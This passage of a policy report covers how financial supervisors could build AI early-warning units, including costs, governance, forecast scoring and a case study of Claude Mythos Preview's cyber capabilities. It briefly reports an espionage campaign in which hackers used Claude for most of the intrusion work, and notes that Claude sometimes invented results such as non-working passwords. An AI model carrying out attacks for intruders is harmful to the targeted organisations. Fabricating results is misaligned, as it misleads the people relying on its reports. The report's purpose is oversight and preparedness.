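IFP's figures show where the money goes. It assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs of employment. It then adds 10% for overheads, and 18% of the new total for outside contracts and computing. For the 184 staff it recommends, this gives

184 × $195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $84 million.

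IFP's formula uses one salary for all staff, so it overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers, who would need pay above the normal cap. IFP also estimated that a reduced centre would cost $26 million. This smaller centre could run basic tests but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. The President's 2027 budget requested $27 million for the centre. A House bill would authorise $20 million, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need about $100 million.

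IFP also calculates that the American centre would receive $850 million a year if it got the same share of its government's budget as its British counterpart does. This is a weak argument for a larger budget, because testing a model costs the same in a large country as in a small one.

Britain is adding to its lead. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports another £120 million for the institute in the autumn Budget, but does not say how many years the money covers.

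### Financial supervisors start from further back

Most financial supervisors do not yet collect the data that such a unit would need. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and financial authorities between October 2025 and January 2026. According to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), only 24% of them collected data on how the industry uses AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years.

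Two years is a long wait at the pace AI is improving. The survey ended before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so some authorities have probably changed their plans. But data on adoption only shows which banks are exposed, so supervisors also need tests to find out what the banks are exposed to.

Supervisors also have reason to ask banks which models they use. In the survey, 76% of industry firms relied on OpenAI, so a flaw in OpenAI's models, or their sudden withdrawal, could affect most of the sector at once. The Cambridge researchers want regulators to adopt AI agents themselves to keep up. A supervisor that does so should be able to switch to another developer's model, or it could lose its own tools in the same incident that disables its banks.

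### Who has to answer a warning

In the United States, Jen Easterly, who led the cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, wants one official to be responsible. Her Oman Observer article, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), proposes an AI risks council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from the main developers would join senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals is, and what the government should do now if it is true.

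Each meeting would produce a classified assessment setting out the evidence for and against each scenario, what remains unknown and the steps to take. The assessment would go to a single senior White House official, who could order more tests, call an emergency response and raise the gravest risks with the president. Easterly says CISA's partnership with technology companies proved that rivals will cooperate on security, but that it lacked this regular schedule and the power to force decisions.

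The best part of the plan is that the council's assessments go to a single official, who alone is responsible for failing to respond. Asking the council for the most dangerous plausible scenario is riskier, because it will find one every week, and after a year the official may stop paying attention. Each scenario therefore needs a probability. Developers should also leave the room before the council writes its assessment, or they will help to judge their own models and hear intelligence about their rivals. Easterly points out that the council needs no new law. It could therefore start quickly, but the next president could abolish it just as quickly.

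In the United States, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, could receive these assessments. In October 2026, President Trump put him in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). But Clayton's task is to coordinate efforts to maintain American leadership in AI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A warning that a delay was needed could conflict with that task.

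On 29 November, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks from AI. The institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). The next day, Burnham published the letter and told MPs that he would chair a new AI Cabinet Committee.

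A Cabinet committee can settle disputes between departments and find money, which no adviser can do. The drawback of sending alerts to it is that ministers have little time and several aims. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* asks the committee both to unlock AI's opportunities and to manage AI safely, and includes no deadline for answering the institute. The Prime Minister also has an AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance has chaired since July, so the institute needs to know which body acts on an alert.

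A standing duty to respond would not depend on an attack to get a leader's attention. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), one commentator says that Burnham became truly concerned only after the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

IFP considers the American centre's independence and access more important than its size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, and to give other agencies evidence about risks in their own fields. For example, the Treasury would handle financial risks, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would handle biological ones. This division is sensible because the agency that receives the evidence also knows who has to prepare. A direct line ensures that the official hears the warning, but the official can still ignore it.

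These proposals are compatible if each body does the work that suits it. One named official should receive the unit's assessment every week and respond to alerts. Ministers should meet once a quarter, and also within a day or two of any alert that requires a decision the official cannot make alone.

### Protecting the unit's judgement

**Developers may gain too much influence.** The British institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it depends on developers for access. Britain's new AI biosecurity initiative will receive £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, techUK reports. IFP would go further by placing the centre's staff inside developers and letting the centre pay developers for safety work. Staff placed in a company would learn of new capabilities earlier, but might come to see the company's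 problems as their own.

A unit can reduce this risk by paying for its own tests, having staff sell any shares in developers, and barring them from judging a former employer's models for two years. This rule might leave a small unit with nobody to test a particular model, so the unit should arrange for another institute to test it.

**Secrecy can hide mistakes.** In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped the American centre from publishing its model assessments, and by August Congress was asking why. Some details have to stay secret because attackers could use them, but the unit can still give the national auditor a dated copy of every estimate on the day it is made. It can then publish the estimates a year later with a note of what happened, so that nobody can rewrite a forecast or quietly drop a false alarm.

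**Politicians may want the unit to reach a different answer.** The White House removed the American centre's director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor resigned about three months later, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and a White House official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reports that some people expect the closer link to bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings.

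The unit needs access to leaders, but they should not be able to edit its estimates. The law could give its head a fixed five-year term and require the government to explain any early dismissal to the legislature. Officials could add a written comment to an assessment but not change the probability it gives.

**Officials may not be required to respond.** They can ignore even a timely finding, as seems to have happened to the American centre. The alert ladder partly addresses this by requiring written replies and naming deputies. If the recipient and the deputy both miss the deadline, the unit should tell the legislature's oversight committee that an alert is unanswered, without revealing its contents.

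### A unit of six people

A bank supervisor could start with the following team. The posts and calendar are illustrative.

| Post | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| **Head** | Chooses the capabilities to watch, signs alerts and briefs the recipient |
| **Scanning analyst** | Follows papers, code, investment and data centres; traces each signal to its origin |
| **Test engineer** | Tests new and open-weight models, and reads the records of each run |
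| **Forecaster** | Collects private estimates, combines the evidence and keeps the score |
| **Bank security specialist** | Measures how long banks need to prepare, and maintains contacts with them |
| **Lawyer and exercise planner** | Negotiates access, drafts orders and runs war games |

Each person should also learn one colleague's job, so the unit can still raise an alert when someone is away. The supervisor would provide payroll, computer security and a press office.

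By IFP's method, this unit would cost about $2.7 million a year at American salaries. About $185,000 of that would go to computing, enough for roughly 430 attack runs on the Zero Energy range at $429 each, the median cost of a GPT-6 Astra run. The unit could not afford to build a similar range or run laboratory studies in biology, so it would need an agreement with a larger institute to use the institute's tests and receive its results.

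| When | What the unit does |
|---|---|
| **Every week** | Monday: log new signals and group them by origin. Tuesday: test new models and tools. Wednesday: give private estimates, then revise them. Thursday: send a one-page assessment to the named official. Friday: scan with no indicator in mind, and chase overdue replies. |
| **Every quarter** | Revise the list of capabilities and their triggers. Compare each reading with the one from a year earlier. Measure the open-weight gap. Telephone a deputy without notice to test the emergency procedure. Brief ministers. |
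| **Every year** | Run a half-day war game and update the response times. Count hits, misses and false alarms. Have an outsider review the methods and staff interests. Publish the previous year's estimates. |

The workload looks manageable. With the 25 capabilities and the error rates from the earlier example, the unit would make about two reviews a week and raise about one alert a month, few enough alerts for one official to answer in writing.

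A supervisor that can afford only two people at first should hire the test engineer and the bank security specialist. It can take forecasts and scans from outside, but no other organisation is likely to test the models its banks use or measure how long those banks need to prepare.

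## Checking the system against the record, with Claude Mythos Preview as the test

A unit that judges its record from memory will probably overrate it, because people who know how something turned out tend to believe they could have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it ended. Those he told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The best protection is estimates that the unit wrote down beforehand and cannot change.

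### Keeping score

Writing a question that someone else can settle later is harder than it looks. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) set a clear deadline of 1 July 2026, but it also required someone to attribute the attack to a state. Attribution can take months, so an attack in June might not have counted.

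Once a question is settled, the unit can calculate a Brier score:

(estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Some forecasters convert the result into a Brier Index, on which 50% equals coin-flip guessing and 100% equals perfect foresight, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

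The three cases below are invented. The supervisor raises an alert at 10%, and banks need six months to prepare.

| | Network takeover | Flaws in payment software | Fake voices that pass telephone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimate** | 57% | 20% | 4% |
| **Alert** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Did the capability arrive by the deadline?** | Yes, four months after the alert | No | Yes |
| **Brier score** | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
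| **Result** | Miss, because the alert came two months late | False alarm | Miss |
| **What the alert changed** | 12 of 30 banks protected their payment systems in time | 20 banks tested their backups and repaired four | Nothing |

The first case counts as a miss despite its respectable Brier score, while the false alarm did some good and has the best score of the three. The unit therefore has to record accuracy, lead time and effect separately. It also needs a suitable baseline for its average score. If a capability is about to arrive in only 5% of reviews, a forecaster who always answered 5% would score about 0.05, so a score just below 0.25 would not show forecasting skill.

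Effects are the hardest to record, because banks might have done the same work without an alert. Within a week of the alert, the unit can ask each recipient what they had already planned. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (2023), a useful precedent from English health care, tracked what became of each technology that scanners had notified to NICE, which advises the health service on treatments.

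### How scanning has fared elsewhere

Few scanning units have checked their own accuracy. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre the way doctors evaluate a diagnostic test. It compared the centre's predictions about new health technologies with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later.

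The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter and had correctly passed over 73% of the rest. Only 14% of the technologies it flagged mattered. These percentages correspond to about seven technologies that mattered, five of which the centre flagged, and about 30 false alarms. With so few technologies that mattered, the true figure for the 71% could be anywhere from 36% to 92%.

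Of the technologies the centre did not flag, 98% proved unimportant, but a centre that never flagged anything would have been right about 94% of the time. Flagged technologies had about a 14% chance of mattering, compared with about 6% for all technologies. On the illustrative alert ladder for banks, 14% is high enough to tell banks privately to start preparing, but well below the 30% needed to ask a developer to restrict a model.

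Simpson and colleagues caution that expert opinion is an imperfect standard, and that the warnings may have reduced the impact they predicted, since the centre existed to help the health service control how new technologies spread. A supervisor of AI can avoid most of the second problem by scoring whether the capability arrived rather than its impact.

Conservationists have a longer record. They began scanning partly because, when President Bush announced support for biofuels in 2006, they had not discussed what this might do to the environment (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019, *Conservation issues on the horizon*). Three years later, they held their first global scan and chose 15 little-known issues.

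In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) searched the scientific literature and the news for those 15 issues. By their count, five had had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. So 11 of the 15 (73%) had at least a moderate effect, or five (33%) if only widespread effects count.

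This is a good result for an exercise with a yearly budget of £9,000, but some of the people who ran the scan also graded it. The review also did not count important issues that the scan had missed, so it shows only roughly how often the scan's picks were right. Sutherland and Ockendon found that specific issues, such as invasive lionfish in the Atlantic, tend to do better than vague ones. They also had trouble finding participants with a good grasp of new technologies, which would be a serious gap in a scan for AI capabilities.

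*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that the conservation scans identified microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing for invasive species about six years before these attracted public attention. To give that much warning of Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities, a scan would have had to identify them six years before Anthropic announced the model, when OpenAI had not yet published GPT-3.

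### How forecasts about AI have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, keeps the best record of forecasts about AI. In 2022, it gathered 169 experts and "superforecasters", people who had predicted very well in earlier tournaments. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions they had forecast had known answers.

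Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, experts had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

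The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. A supervisor therefore can't correct expert forecasts by always assuming faster progress, though forecasts of AI test results have mostly been too low.

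Individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat the formula, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suit a formula. Still, any unit can calculate a trend forecast with little effort, so it should record one beside every expert estimate and score both.

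Experts in biology made a similar mistake about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. Most of them expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025.

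The median expert in the same group also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. A supervisor can use this conditional forecast even if the experts misjudge when that will happen. It can agree beforehand how to respond to a fivefold rise in risk, and act when test results show that AI has reached the level.

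The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out under the article that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. The forecast was clearly too low, but the improvement in ability was smaller than it looks in percentages.

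A later survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview to its results at 3.1 hours.

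The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, close to the average since 2019. At the more recent rate of 4.2 months, the record would have reached about six hours by the end of the year. The experts expected progress to slow just as one model nearly reached the level they had forecast. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview before the survey began, so the experts could at least have known that it existed.

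Many of the panel's forecasts about actual harm are still open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. A unit in this position should keep its original rule and record the event as a near miss, or it will end up rewriting its questions to fit what happened.

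### What was public before April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the best available test of whether this kind of work could have warned financial supervisors. The main dates are below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **November 2025** | Anthropic reports an espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude for most of the work |
| **December 2025** | The AI Security Institute publishes a doubling time of about eight months for cyber tasks |
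| **5 February 2026** | OpenAI gives a model its first "High" rating for cyber capability |
| **February 2026** | The institute revises its doubling time to 4.7 months, internally |
| **7 April 2026** | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release |
| **13 April 2026** | The institute publishes its first test results |
| **May 2026** | The institute publishes the February revision and reports that two models have exceeded it |

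The espionage report was the most concrete of the early signals, because it described real attacks. Anthropic said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had targeted about 30 organisations, and that people had stepped in at only a few points in the campaign. It also said Claude had sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. A reader in November could reasonably have concluded either that autonomous attacks had arrived or that they were still unreliable.

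OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex was weaker evidence because it was a precaution. OpenAI might have given the same rating to a model that fell short of the threshold.

The third signal, the British trend, was flawed because it used a doubling time of eight months, which the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* called "an estimated upper bound". Few readers would have noticed that the true doubling time could be shorter. By February, the institute's estimate was 4.7 months, which cut the time for three doublings from 24 months to about 14.

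Some of the difference may come from the choice of period. The published chart began in early 2023, while the February estimate covered only the time since late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason before they answer. But AISI found that the new figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any single model. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also shortened the project's estimates for software tasks, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, using only models older than Mythos Preview.

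When the UK government presented the trends report, it said it was learning to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". But the public did not see the February figure until May, a month after the announcement that made it urgent.

### After the announcement

Governments reacted quickly once they knew about Mythos Preview. The institute published its results six days after the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The US Treasury called in the heads of large banks within days of the announcement. Finance ministers and central bankers discussed the model at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings in Washington, which happened to fall that month.

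The steps that told firms what to do took longer. By May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published advice on using AI to find software flaws. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, held its briefing on the model after the spring meetings, and financial supervisors issued guidance later. President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary model testing on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement.

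A newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the one in the institute's first results. It was the first model to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A supervisor that treated the April result as final would have had outdated information within weeks, even though no new model had come out.

There is no public record of a formal alert to banks before 7 April. The case counts as a miss under the scoring rules above, though the financial supervisors involved had no alert system of this kind and so made no forecast to score.

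### A jump or the usual trend?

People who think Mythos Preview was close to trend can cite general measures. Epoch AI describes the rise of its capabilities index since September 2024, a period that includes the model's release, with a single rate. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data on software tasks also makes little difference to the trend. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from that data without the model and 4 months with it.

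Mythos Preview was far above trend in cyber. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could complete 16-minute cyber tasks with 80% success. Just over six months later, that task length would have grown to about 28 minutes with a doubling time of eight months, or about 40 minutes with one of 4.7 months. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the longest tasks, which AISI estimated would take an expert at least eight hours. Even if another model was somewhat ahead of Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, that could not explain a difference this large.

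The exact size of the jump is unknown because AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and six tasks are too few to show where the model would begin to fail. AISI also limited the amount of text each model could process, which made the scores comparable but understated what the models could do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon solved five of the same six tasks every time, so Claude Mythos Preview was not a complete exception. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a faster trend or a one-off break.

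Both views can be right, because a general index dilutes a jump in one field. If cyber tests made up a tenth of a simple average and a model gained 30 points on those tests alone, the average would rise by only three points. A bank supervisor that followed only the general index would have had no reason to act in April.

### What might have given an earlier warning

The following is inference made with hindsight, and readers should discount it accordingly.

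How early a warning had to come depends on how long banks need to prepare and how soon open-weight models match closed ones. If banks need six months and open-weight models catch up after four, the warning had to come two months before the announcement, by about 7 February 2026. If catching up takes seven months, the deadline moves to 7 May, and banks that began work on the day of the announcement would have finished in time. Epoch's October estimate for cyber tasks suggests that the longer gap may have been closer to the truth. But nobody could have relied on this in February, and attackers might have stolen the model or found a substitute sooner.

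The espionage report gave banks the most time to prepare. Those that began in mid-November would have finished in mid-May, almost three months before the earlier date for an open-weight copy. Cheap measures didn't require conclusive evidence. A supervisor that started with a probability of 5% would have crossed the 10% threshold if the signals available by early February had about doubled the odds of the capability. The espionage report alone could plausibly have done that. Faster repairs and offline copies of records would have been sensible first steps.

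Sharing the February revision with other supervisors immediately would have taken almost no effort. If a response takes six months, the trigger for starting it is 59% of the dangerous task length at the old rate and 41% at the new one, so a supervisor using the new rate would have acted earlier on the same test result. Supervisors still could not have predicted Mythos Preview from the revision, because the model was far above the new trend as well.

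Only information from inside Anthropic could have revealed the jump itself. If the company had been required to tell a supervisor when its tests first showed the ability, the warning would have come before the announcement, though we don't know by how long. AISI describes its first tests as "pre-deployment", but Anthropic withheld the model from general release, so the phrase doesn't show that AISI had access before 7 April. AISI could have warned banks of the danger only if it had been free to tell them.

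Calling the banks together sooner after the announcement would have helped very little, because the Treasury did so within days. Many supervisors would have struggled to identify the most exposed banks, since only 24% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on the industry's use of AI.

A threshold low enough to flag Mythos Preview would have flagged other risks too. A supervisor that acted on the espionage report would probably also have had to raise an alert about biological weapons, because in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make them. It would then have needed resources for both responses. Anyone who claims that the November signal was clear enough has to account for the resources those other alerts would have required.

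The unit can test such claims more fairly by asking people who don't know what happened next. It could give outside analysts a file of documents from the months before an event, with names and dates removed, and a similar file from a period when nothing followed. If the analysts would raise an alert equally often for both, the signals were not as clear as they now seem. Most specialists already know what happened with Mythos Preview, so the unit should prepare these files for less famous cases and keep a record of its own weekly estimates to check after the next event.
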